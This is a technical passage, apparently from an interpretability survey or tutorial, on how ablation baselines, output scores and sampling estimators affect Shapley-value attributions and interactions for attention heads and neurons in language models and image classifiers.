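The choice of components also affects results in real models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models, using either heads and whole MLP layers (234 to 1,188 components per model) or single MLP neurons (at least 229,376). For each prompt they kept the top 10 percent of components by a gradient-based score, and they defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts. In the median case, the task circuit covered 89 percent of a single prompt's heads and layers, but only 4 percent of its neurons. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks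 than the circuits of heads and layers. With heads and layers, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

Attention heads are a reasonable unit for finding backups, since most known examples are heads. The experimenter still has to decide whether to ablate a head at every token position or only at some, and which components to leave out of the game. If only the attention heads are players, the MLPs and token embeddings stay in place in every coalition.

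### The output score

Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit difference, which is 0 when both are ablated. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the logit difference. It is 0.50 with neither head, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both. The pair difference is

- in logits: 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0
- in probability: 0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.50 = −0.41.

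Neither head compensates for the other's removal, but on the probability scale they look like substitutes. Removing either one lowers the probability by 0.045, and removing both lowers it by almost 0.5. This is because the probability was already close to 1 with one head in place, so the second could raise it only slightly.

The result also depends on the starting value of the logit difference. The table shows the same calculation for lower starting values and includes the natural logarithm of the probability, another common score.

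| Logit difference with both heads ablated | Interaction in logits | In probability | In log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| −6 | 0 | +0.41 | −0.60 |

The same two heads can look like substitutes, independent contributors or partners when scored by probability, but they always look like substitutes when scored by log-probability, because log-probability rises more slowly as the logit difference grows. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* scores its subsets of five heads by log-probability, so some of the redundancy in such results could come from the choice of score.

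Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, but note that no metric is perfect and that the metric partly defines the task. They also separate two aims that researchers often mix: finding the components that improve performance, and reproducing the model's behaviour, including the parts that hurt performance. A negative name mover head gets a negative value if the score is the logit difference, but it can get a positive value if the score is closeness to the intact model's output, because removing the head moves the output away from the original.

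Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general result about curved scores. They treat a component and all the paths around it as two players, each set to its activation from either the clean or the corrupted prompt. The size of the interaction between the two is at most

(change in the component's output) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature of the score).

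Curvature here means how far the output score departs from a linear function of the residual stream. The interaction is zero if the combined effect of the two changes equals the sum of their separate effects. The baseline matters because the bound on the interaction is smaller when the replacement is closer to the original activation. Changing the corrupted prompts for the IOI task lowered the rank agreement between noising and denoising scores from 0.919 to 0.509.

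### Four baselines for one pair of heads

Let the output be min(a + b, 1), where a and b are what heads A and B write. On the prompt of interest, both write 1. Across other inputs, each writes 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the two always agree. We can replace an ablated head's output in four ways:

- Zero: write 0.
- Mean: write 0.5, the head's average.
- Independent resampling: draw a separate donor input for each ablated head and use what the head writes there.
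- Joint resampling: draw one donor input and use it for all the ablated heads.

For resampling, v(S) is the average over many draws.

| Baseline | Score with neither head | Score with one head | Shapley value of each head | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent resampling | 0.75 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| Joint resampling | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

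Ablating one head has no effect under any of the four baselines, because the other head still writes 1. The baselines differ only when both heads are ablated. With mean ablation, the two outputs of 0.5 add up to 1, so the full output remains and the ablation doesn't reveal the redundancy, even though neither head ever writes 0.5 on a real input. With independent resampling, the output is lost only if both draws are 0, which happens with probability 1/4. With joint resampling, both heads take the same value, so the output is lost with probability 1/2.

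In this example, the total that the Shapley values divide, v(N) − v(∅), ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the baseline. The sizes of Shapley values from different baselines are therefore not comparable, although their rankings may be.

A deliberately chosen donor can produce either extreme. If both heads write 0 on the donor, the scores match those for zero ablation, and if both write 1, all the scores are 0. Joint resampling averages the two cases. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about the IOI task, where replacing a name with a random one in the corrupted prompt changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name.

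### Which question each baseline answers

Zero ablation measures how the output changes when a component's entire contribution is removed, including its average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this method because it tests whether reasoning models depend on certain heads, and because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads in a pilot test. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when nothing replaces them.

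Mean ablation measures how much the output depends on what is unusual about an input relative to a reference dataset, so the result changes with the dataset. If a head indicates on every IOI sentence that a name should come next, replacing its output with the mean over IOI sentences keeps that signal, while using the mean over general text removes most of it.

Resampling measures what the output loses when the ablated components carry information about a different input. If each component's value comes from an independently drawn donor, the ablated components also contradict one another, and the score includes the effects of those contradictions. When all the values come from the same donor, the ablated components are consistent with one another and conflict only with the components left in place. Joint resampling is therefore better for finding substitutes, which tend to carry the same information.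 Resampling substitutes separately creates combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a = 0 with b = 1 in the example, and these can hide the loss.

No baseline suits every purpose, so Aghilar and colleagues treat the background distribution as part of the definition of what they estimate.

### Results under more than one baseline

In practice, the choice of baseline matters less than the example suggests when most of the network stays intact. *Beyond Importance* (2026) scored 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall, using a variance-based measure of each group's influence. The MLP in the first layer ranked highest whether the replacement came from another prompt, a mean or zeros, although the sizes of the scores changed. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with means instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

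The agreement no longer holds when the experimenter keeps only a small set of components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and identified small sets of MLP neurons and attention channels (single dimensions of a head's output) that account for each prediction.

| | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that change when these components are removed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
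| Predictions that survive when only these components are kept | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Oskin attributes the high figure for zeros to the large amount that other components write against the predicted token. Zeroing those components removes this negative contribution along with everything else they contribute, so a few remaining components can produce the answer more easily than they would in the intact model.

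Results also depended on the baseline in other recent experiments. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits by swapping in activations from corrupted prompts. When it used mean activations instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation fell to an accuracy of 0, while a third kept 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the baseline grows with the number of ablated connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the range of inputs from which they were extracted. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when ablated activations were replaced with resampled ones, but disappeared when they were replaced with zeros or means. Accuracy also depended on the type of component ablated. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing whole components outside the circuit left accuracy at 35 to 90 percent, while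 zeroing individual connections left it at no more than 0.5 percent.

Keeping few components can also make a set of heads look more important than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained about 70 percent of its full accuracy when all heads outside a particular set were zeroed. Removing that set from the intact model lowered accuracy by only about 6 percent. The paper gives two possible explanations. Heads outside the set may substitute for it when it is removed, or zeroing the other heads may remove some that interfere with the answer.

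These experiments tested circuits and groups of components, not Shapley values. They are relevant because Shapley values average over the heavily ablated networks where different baselines give different results.

### Unnatural states in small coalitions

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so in a model with 144 heads, half the weight in a head's score goes to coalitions containing at most 71 of the other 143 heads.

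Heavily ablated networks account for a larger share of the Shapley value when heads are redundant. Suppose two of the 144 heads are perfect substitutes, so each adds to the score only when the other is missing. If s of the other 143 heads are in place, the chance that the substitute is missing is 1 − s/143. About three quarters of each head's Shapley value therefore comes from networks with at least half of the heads ablated. For a group of three substitutes, the share is about seven eighths. Scores meant to reveal redundancy therefore depend most on networks that are far from normal operation.

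Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric example to show how mixing activations creates unnatural states. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a disc of radius r around the origin, and one input gives (r, 0) while another gives (0, r). Combining the first number from one with the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. They prove that such mixtures eventually leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the coordinates. Every partial coalition is a mixture of this kind, since some components keep their activations and others get replacements.

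Moving activations outside their natural region may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates computations that the network doesn't use on real inputs. The experimenter may then see the expected answer and attribute it to the wrong mechanism.

Such cases are hard to recognise from the activations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt but could become active when an experimenter altered an activation. Among the interventions that produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen tried to identify those that had relied on a hidden pathway. The distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one identified them poorly, scoring between 0.21 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better test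 was to restrict later neurons to their normal ranges and check whether the answer stayed the same. This test scored at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one setting, where the method had to search for an effective change outside the directions that normally carry the information. Liu and Chen altered one activation at a time, so the low figures are reassuring for single interventions but may not hold when evaluating a small coalition, which alters a hundred or more heads.

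The baseline affects which coalitions put the network in the least natural states. Under zero or mean ablation, the network generally moves further from normal operation as more components are ablated. Under joint resampling, the fully ablated network can be close to a normal run on the donor input, provided the players include everything that carries information about the original prompt. The least natural states are then likely to be those with about half the players ablated, which mix activations from the two inputs. Joint resampling therefore suits the Shapley value better than the Banzhaf value, which puts nearly all its weight on coalitions of about that size.

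If only the heads are players, even the empty coalition mixes information from the original and corrupted prompts, because the embeddings and MLPs still carry information about the original. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with their activations on a corrupted prompt, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by more. Restoring the other 118 heads to the fully ablated network therefore lowers the logit difference further, and some of those heads will get negative credit during that restoration regardless of what they do in normal operation.

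### Fitting the baseline

One remedy is to learn the replacement values. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how a poor baseline creates false interactions between input variables. Its example is the function w(x − 2)(y − 3), which equals w at x = 3 and y = 4. If the baselines are 2 for x and 3 for y, masking either variable makes the output 0, so the only dividend is w for the pair and each variable's Shapley value is w/2. If both baselines are 1, the dividends are −4w for x, −3w for y and 6w for the pair, and the Shapley values become −w for x and 0 for y.

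One proposal is to learn the baselines that give the simplest description, with few, weak interactions. This would be risky when looking for redundant heads. In the min(a + b, 1) example, the mean baseline would look ideal by that standard because it removes every interaction, but it also removes all evidence that the output requires at least one of the heads.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) instead replace a component with the constant a* that minimises the average difference between the outputs of the ablated and intact models on a task. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without any information from that component about the current input.

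Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information the component carried, from spoofing, the harm caused by the replacement itself. Spoofing may make later layers respond as if the input were a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. Zeros, means and random donors all delete the same information, so any loss beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. A random replacement cannot have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants.

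On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, spoofing seems to account for most of the measured damage. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 percent of the loss under resampling and 33 percent of the loss under mean ablation. The component ranking from optimal ablation was also the closest to the ranking from matched corrupted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling.

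The best constant depends on what else is ablated, which is a problem for Shapley values. In the example with two heads, suppose we fit the constants by squared error over all inputs. If only A is ablated, the best constant is 0, since B always writes what A would have written and the output doesn't change. If both are ablated, the output is the same for every input, and the best constants are a pair that adds up to 0.5. On the prompt of interest, the refitted constants give each head a Shapley value of 0.25 and the pair a difference of −0.5, the same as joint resampling.

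An exact calculation would therefore need a new fit for every coalition. Li and Janson consider this intractable even for the candidate circuits in a greedy search, and instead train the constants together with a mask that selects the circuit. For Shapley values, one could similarly train one constant per head over randomly sampled coalitions, but each would then be a compromise between coalitions that need different constants.

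Later results on optimal ablation are mixed. Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants separately from the circuit search to save compute. Circuits found with these constants reproduced the models about as well as circuits found with means, and worse than circuits found with corrupted prompts. They expected corrupted prompts to do better, because their evaluation also used them. In a model with a known circuit, where the evaluation could compare edges directly, means scored 0.78 out of 1, optimal constants 0.77 and corrupted prompts 0.73. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids training by approximating the loss as a quadratic function. The best constant is then a weighted mean of the component's activations, with more weight where the loss is more sharply curved, minus a correction for the slope. If the curvature is equal everywhere and the slopes cancel, this is the ordinary mean.

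Even a perfectly fitted constant will make a head look unimportant if the head does the same thing on every input in the task, because the constant can do it too.

### Staying close to the intact network

Another remedy is to ablate fewer components at a time. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* first zeroed 32 random heads per test, then repeated the analysis with 8 to reduce the side effects of ablating many at once. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranked 1,152 heads by ablating a random 5 percent of them in each of 200 tests and fitting a regression to the results.

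Ablating fewer heads keeps the network closer to normal operation, but it rarely produces the states that reveal redundancy, in which redundant heads are missing together. With 5 percent of heads ablated at random, both heads of a given pair are missing in about one in 400 tests, so 200 tests would probably not remove both even once. The three name movers of the IOI circuit would all be missing in about one in 8,000 tests. In an OR pair, a head would get an average credit of only 0.05, because its substitute is present 95 percent of the time.

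Choosing a small set of players works better when the experimenter already suspects which heads are substitutes. Aghilar and colleagues ablated every subset of ten chosen heads but left the other 134 in place, so most heads remained even in the smallest coalition. The scores cover only the chosen heads, and they can still understate a head's importance if a backup outside the set compensates for its removal.

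Reporting scores by coalition size requires no such guess. For each size, the experimenter averages what the component adds to coalitions of that size. The Shapley value is the plain average of these numbers, so an experimenter who samples coalitions can save them at no extra cost. They also show differences that the Shapley value loses:

| Game | Added to 0 others | Added to 1 other | Added to 2 others | Shapley value |
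|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR pair | 1 | 0 | – | 1/2 |
| AND pair | 0 | 1 | – | 1/2 |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

In a model with 144 heads, two perfect substitutes would each give a straight line falling from 1 to 0 as more heads are restored, and a head with a fixed effect would give a flat line. If the values become erratic below some size, a reader can discount that part of the score. The experimenter can instead recompute the average over larger coalitions only, but the result is no longer a Shapley value and doesn't satisfy efficiency.

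### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret or reproduce such scores:

- The components, how many there are, the token positions at which they were ablated, and everything that stayed in place in all coalitions.
- The exact output score, including the right and wrong answer tokens, and its values for the intact and the fully ablated network.
- The replacement values and the dataset behind them. For means, this includes whether each token position has its own mean. For resampling, it includes the number of donors and whether the ablated components shared one.
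- For fitted constants, the loss function and the coalitions used to fit them.
- The weights given to different coalitions, and the average contribution at each coalition size.
- The rankings and the signs of the main interactions under at least one other baseline. Zero ablation and joint resampling make a useful pair, since mean ablation can hide substitutes completely.

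## Estimating the scores with a limited number of ablations

Measuring a single v(S) requires running the network over a batch of prompts with one set of components ablated. The table gives the computing time for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, assuming a tenth of a second per batch.

| Measurement | Evaluations of v | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each head | 144 | 14 seconds |
| Remove each pair of heads | 10,296 | 17 minutes |
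| Remove each group of three | 487,344 | 14 hours |
| All coalitions of 10 chosen heads | 1,024 | 2 minutes |
| All coalitions of 20 chosen heads | 1,048,576 | 29 hours |
| All coalitions of 144 heads | 2¹⁴⁴, about 2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³⁴ years |

Removing every pair of heads, or even every group of three, is computationally feasible, but it only covers networks that keep at least 141 of their 144 heads. Shapley values and interaction indices average over coalitions of every size, so for a whole model one has to estimate them from a sample of coalitions.

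### Sampling orderings

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value:

1. Measure v(∅) and v(N) once.
2. Draw a random ordering of the heads.
3. Starting with every head ablated, restore the heads in that order and measure v after each one.
4. Credit each head with the change in v when it came back.
5. Repeat with new orderings and average each head's credits.

Each ordering takes 143 new evaluations and yields one credit for every head. If all evaluations use the same prompts, the credits in an ordering add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency even with a single ordering.

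Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, work out how many orderings are enough. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements can stray from its expected value. One head's estimate is within ε of its Shapley value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of orderings m satisfies

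m ≥ r² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where r is the gap between the largest and smallest credit the head could get. If v lies between 0 and 1, credits lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For an error of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, one head needs about 2,950 orderings. All heads can share the same orderings, but a joint guarantee has to divide the 5 percent risk among 144 heads. This raises the number to about 6,900 orderings, or roughly a million evaluations.

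This bound is pessimistic because it allows for a head that adds 1 in half the orderings and subtracts 1 in the other half, so that its credits have a variance of 1. If restoring a head never lowers the score, however, the 144 credits in each ordering are at least 0 and add up to at most 1, so their squares also add up to at most 1. The average variance across the heads is then at most 1/144.

An error of 0.05 is too large to be useful here because the Shapley values of 144 heads add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.007. By Hoeffding's bound, reducing the error to 0.005 would take a hundred times as many orderings, or about 99 million evaluations. For a head whose credits have a standard deviation of 0.05, the usual normal approximation gives only 384 orderings, or about 55,000 evaluations.

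The normal approximation can fail for redundant heads because their credits are large but rare. Each of ten perfect copies gets a credit of 1 in a tenth of the orderings and 0 in the rest. After 20 sampled orderings, a particular copy has a 12 percent chance of having received no credit. Its estimated score and observed variance are then both 0, so it looks like a null player measured without error.

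Using each ordering together with its reverse reduces the noise, as Rozemberczki and colleagues describe. For two substitutes, one ordering gives all the credit to A and the reverse gives it all to B, so each averages 1/2, which is its exact Shapley value. One such pair of orderings also gives the exact values in any game without interactions among three or more components. With three substitutes, a pair gives 1/2 each to the first and last components in the ordering and 0 to the middle one, so the experimenter still needs many orderings to reach 1/3 each.

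### Regression on random coalitions

An alternative is to measure v on random coalitions and fit a score βᵢ to each head, so that v(S) is as close as possible to v(∅) plus the scores of the heads in S. The weight of each coalition in the fit determines what the scores mean. They equal the Shapley values if the fit is exact for the empty and full coalitions and every other coalition has the weight

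(n − 1) / [c × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where c is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built the KernelSHAP estimator on this result in 2017.

For the unequal substitutes from earlier, which score 1.0 and 0.8 alone and 1.0 together, the two single-component coalitions have equal weight, so the fit minimises (β_A − 1.0)² + (β_B − 0.8)² while keeping β_A + β_B = 1.0. The separate scores add up to 1.8, which is 0.8 too much, so the best fit subtracts 0.4 from each. This gives the Shapley values, 0.6 and 0.4.

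KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights, which favour very small and very large coalitions. With 144 heads, about 18 percent of the draws have exactly one head in place or one missing, and only 0.25 percent have exactly 72 in place.

If all coalitions have the same weight and the constant is free, the regression gives Banzhaf values instead. A head's score is then the average of v over coalitions that include it, minus the average over those that don't. Each evaluation helps estimate every head's score, so Hoeffding's bound requires about 6,900 coalitions for all 144 Banzhaf values, compared with 6,900 whole orderings for the Shapley values. The drawback is that nearly all of these coalitions have about half the heads ablated.

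Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, compared the original method with a provably unbiased version. On four datasets, the unbiased version needed at least 20 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, while the original's bias was negligible. They also found that measuring each sampled coalition together with its complement (all the heads it leaves out) made the original about nine times faster on average.

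### Why complements help

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain the gain by splitting v into an odd part and an even part. With S′ as the complement of S:

- odd part of v(S) = [v(S) − v(S′)] / 2
- even part of v(S) = [v(S) + v(S′)] / 2

They prove that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and that sampling complements together keeps the even part from adding noise to the estimates. The OR and AND games show what the even part contains:

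| | Neither in place | One in place | Both in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd part, OR | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Odd part, AND | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Even part, OR | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Even part, AND | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The two games have the same Shapley values because their odd parts are identical. Only their even parts distinguish substitutes from partners. More generally, a pair score depends only on the even part if it weights a context and its mirror image equally, as the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap do. For an odd function, the pair differences in the two contexts are equal and opposite, so they cancel. An estimator that keeps only v(S) − v(S′) therefore discards the evidence of redundancy. Experimenters should store both measurements, since computing their sum requires no extra ablations.

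*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators on 15 games with 13 to 111 players. The table shows typical errors, as a percentage of the overall size of the scores, for a model that predicts crime rates from 101 input features.

| Estimator | 1,024 evaluations | 8,192 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP without complements | 18% | 5.7% |
| Random orderings | 13% | 4.6% |
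| Leverage SHAP (regression with complements) | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| OddSHAP (fits the odd part, including larger groups) | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| ShapleyOG (chooses coalitions adaptively) | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Random orderings reached an error of 13 percent after about ten orderings, which suggests that Hoeffding's bound can be quite pessimistic. Plain KernelSHAP did worse, so regression without complements does not improve on random orderings in this game.

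ShapleyOG fits a statistical model that predicts v for untested coalitions and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions. It then measures v for the pair of complementary coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. The extra computation is worthwhile when each evaluation of v takes about a tenth of a second or longer. On a few of the smaller games, non-adaptive estimators were more accurate.

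All 15 games concern input features, and the largest explain ensembles of decision trees. Ablated heads may be harder to score than input features, because a group of substitutes creates dividends for subsets of every size up to the whole group, and the network may abruptly stop working as more heads are removed.

### How many prompts per coalition

With a fixed amount of compute, one can measure many coalitions on a few prompts each or a few coalitions on many prompts. Suppose m random orderings each use p freshly drawn prompts. The variance of a head's estimated score is

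(variance between orderings) / m + (variance between prompts) / (m × p).

If computation is proportional to m × p, then for a fixed amount of computation the second term is fixed and the first is smallest when p = 1. Covert and Lee use this approach for scores averaged over a dataset, drawing a new input with each coalition, and found it much faster than evaluating every coalition on the whole dataset. A GPU processes a batch of prompts almost as quickly as a single prompt, so moderate batches are sensible. The experimenter should still use the same prompts throughout an ordering, or differences between prompts will be mistaken for differences between heads.

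### Why interactions are noisier

Like dividends, interactions get noisier as groups grow. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², a head's credit has variance 2σ² and a pair difference has variance 4σ². There are also far more pairs than heads. Sampling contexts separately for all 10,296 pairs would take about 1.7 billion evaluations to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 by Hoeffding's bound.

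Using every coalition to estimate the score of every pair greatly reduces the number of evaluations needed. If a coin flip decides whether each component joins a coalition, about 41,000 evaluations guarantee the same accuracy for all pairs at once, six times as many as for the single-head Banzhaf values. Each additional member of a group doubles the standard error, so scores for groups of three need about four times as many coalitions as scores for pairs. The effects to be detected also shrink as the number of copies grows.

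Using the same prompts for all four coalitions removes much of the noise that comes from the prompts. Suppose one prompt happens to raise the logit difference by 2 in all four. The pair difference adds two of the scores and subtracts the other two, so the shift cancels. More generally, let a be the correlation between the errors of coalitions that differ by one component, and b the correlation for those that differ by two. The variance is then

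4σ² × (1 + b − 2a).

If both correlations are 0.99, the variance with shared prompts is a hundredth of the variance with independent prompts. Shared prompts don't reduce real variation between contexts, such as the change of sign in the two-out-of-three vote.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou were the first to estimate Shapley values for the components of a large network. They scored all 17,216 filters before the output layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and ablated each filter by replacing its output with its mean over validation images. The value function was the accuracy on 128 images, newly sampled for each ordering from a set of 25,000.

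Their algorithm samples orderings. For each one, it starts from the intact network and removes filters one at a time, which gives the same credits as restoring them in the opposite order. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it counts all remaining credits in that ordering as 0, a shortcut called truncation. Removing about 10 percent of the filters at random was enough to break Inception-v3, so truncation avoids more than 90 percent of the evaluations. The paper gives the threshold as 20 percent accuracy in one place and 10 percent in another.

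The other shortcut is a bandit rule, named after the problem of finding the best of several slot machines. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify only the 100 most important filters. For each filter, the algorithm keeps a range that probably contains its true score. It stops sampling a filter once the current hundredth-highest score falls outside that range, because the filter is then clearly above or below the cutoff.

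On SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters and is smaller than Inception-v3, the bandit rule needed 8.7 percent as many samples as plain sampling, and the two sets of scores agreed closely (R² of 0.975 and a rank correlation of 0.988). There is no such comparison for Inception-v3, where the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on held-out images from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based score, twice as many had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance.

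Ghorbani and Zou also changed the value function to find filters with other roles:

- **Single classes.** With accuracy on one class as the score, removing the top 40 filters severely damaged recognition of that class but left overall performance intact. In the four classes they show, these filters mattered more than those chosen by single-ablation effect.
- **Biased predictions.** In a SqueezeNet trained to classify gender from photographs, removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 percent.
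- **Adversarial attacks.** Removing 16 filters lowered the success rate of an existing attack on Inception-v3 from nearly 100 to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74 to 67 percent. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still fool the network.

They also trained a SqueezeNet with dropout on its filters, which should encourage redundancy. The scores were more concentrated around 0, and removing nearly half the filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, did little harm to the network's performance. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed it.

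The confidence ranges in the bandit rule come from a bound that combines the observed variance with a fixed allowance for credits as large as 1. At Ghorbani and Zou's tolerance of 0.0001, the allowance alone requires about 86,000 samples, even for a filter whose credits never vary. Plain sampling took around 100,000. The allowance protects against rare, large credits, which are typical of substitutes, though Ghorbani and Zou call the bound pessimistic. Their Inception-v3 run used only 3,000 orderings, too few for the hundredth filter to meet the stated stopping rule, so they presumably stopped it before then.

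### What truncation does to substitutes

When filters are removed one by one, a group of substitutes gets credit only when the last of them is removed. If the algorithm stops after removing a fraction f of the filters, a filter with a fixed effect keeps a fraction f of its credit. Two substitutes keep only f² and three keep f³, because all of them must be among the filters already removed. When f is 10 percent, these fractions are 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. Truncation can therefore rank redundant components too low.

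How much credit the substitutes lose when orderings are stopped early depends on how the score behaves after the stopping point. If accuracy is below 20 percent and stays there, no omitted credit can exceed 0.2, and the omitted credits in an ordering add up to no more than 0.2, so completing the orderings would have given the substitutes little extra. The problem then lies in the value function, because a network that breaks after losing 10 percent of its filters rarely reaches a state where a whole redundant group is missing but everything else still works.

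Truncation is riskier with the logit difference, which can keep changing after the model stops answering correctly and can rise again when a negative name mover is ablated. An experimenter can run a few orderings to the end to measure how much credit truncation would have omitted.

The bandit rule can also make the scores of copies less precise. Copies split their credit, which lowers their scores, so they may all fall below the cutoff. The algorithm then stops sampling them early.

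### Larger models

For a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, Hoeffding's bound requires about 8,500 orderings for an error of 0.05, or about 8.7 million evaluations. GPT-2 small requires only slightly fewer orderings, but each ordering for the larger model has seven times as many evaluations, and each evaluation takes much more compute. Estimators developed since Neuron Shapley need fewer evaluations, and methods such as ProxySPEX reduce the number further by assuming that only a few interactions are large.

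Scoring whole layers also saves compute. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) samples sets of layers to keep and scores each set by how well the pruned model predicts text. It draws a fixed number of sets of each chosen size, but the results estimate Shapley values only if all sizes are included and weighted equally. Layer scores also don't show redundancy within a layer.

*All for 1-Bit* (2026) also computes Shapley values for layers, but it shrinks each layer's internal dimension instead of removing the layer. A network of degraded layers is less likely to fail completely, so small coalitions may be more informative. The scores then measure sensitivity to compression, and a weakened layer may still work well enough that the scores don't reveal its backup.

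*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* scores the 704 heads of TinyLlama with a pairwise approximation of the Shapley value. An approximation that includes only the dividends of single heads and pairs works badly for large groups of substitutes. It gives each of k perfect copies a score of 1 − (k − 1)/2, while the exact Shapley value is 1/k. Three copies therefore get 0 each instead of 1/3, and ten copies get −3.5 each instead of 0.1.

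### Choosing a method

For a network about the size of GPT-2 small, a reasonable procedure is:

1. **Time one evaluation and remove each head once.** If there is enough compute, remove each pair too. This finds indispensable heads and simple pairs of substitutes.
2. **Enumerate if there are at most about 15 candidates.** Fifteen components have 32,768 coalitions, which take 55 minutes at a tenth of a second each. The same table yields every Shapley value, interaction index, dividend and OR term, with no sampling error for the chosen prompts.
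3. **Sample if the candidates are unknown.** Regression with complements makes better use of each evaluation. In a ten-variable example, *Shapley Values* (2025) finds that an ordering and its reverse give a more precise estimate than one pair of complements, but they take ten times as many evaluations. When evaluations are the main expense, it recommends the regression. Orderings are still useful for recording a head's average credit at each coalition size.
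4. **Use the sample to choose a smaller set, then enumerate that set.** Single-ablation effects are a poor basis for this choice, because they exclude backups. A better way to find candidates is to ablate the main heads and remeasure each remaining head, which takes fewer than 144 further evaluations.

Even exact scores depend on which heads are in the set. If the scores change substantially when the experimenter adds a few more heads, the original set probably omitted a head that can substitute for one of its members or works together with one.

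Enumerating every coalition also doesn't show whether the results hold for other prompts. For scores between 0 and 1, a bound from Aghilar and colleagues requires about 2,100 random prompts per coalition to estimate all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence.

### Checking convergence

Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error is a small fraction, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions, so one can use an early estimate of the error to predict how many coalitions are needed. If the largest standard error is 8 percent of the gap after 500 coalitions, reaching 2 percent will take about 16 times as many, or 8,000.

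This rule can miss substitutes whose rare credits have not yet appeared in the sample, so it helps to include components with known scores. An experimenter can give one important head two artificial switches and ablate the head only when both are off. The switches are perfect substitutes, so their Shapley values should be equal and their interaction negative. A third switch that controls nothing should get a score of 0, and if the scores are estimated by regression, its estimate indicates the noise level. None of the switches require changing the network's weights.

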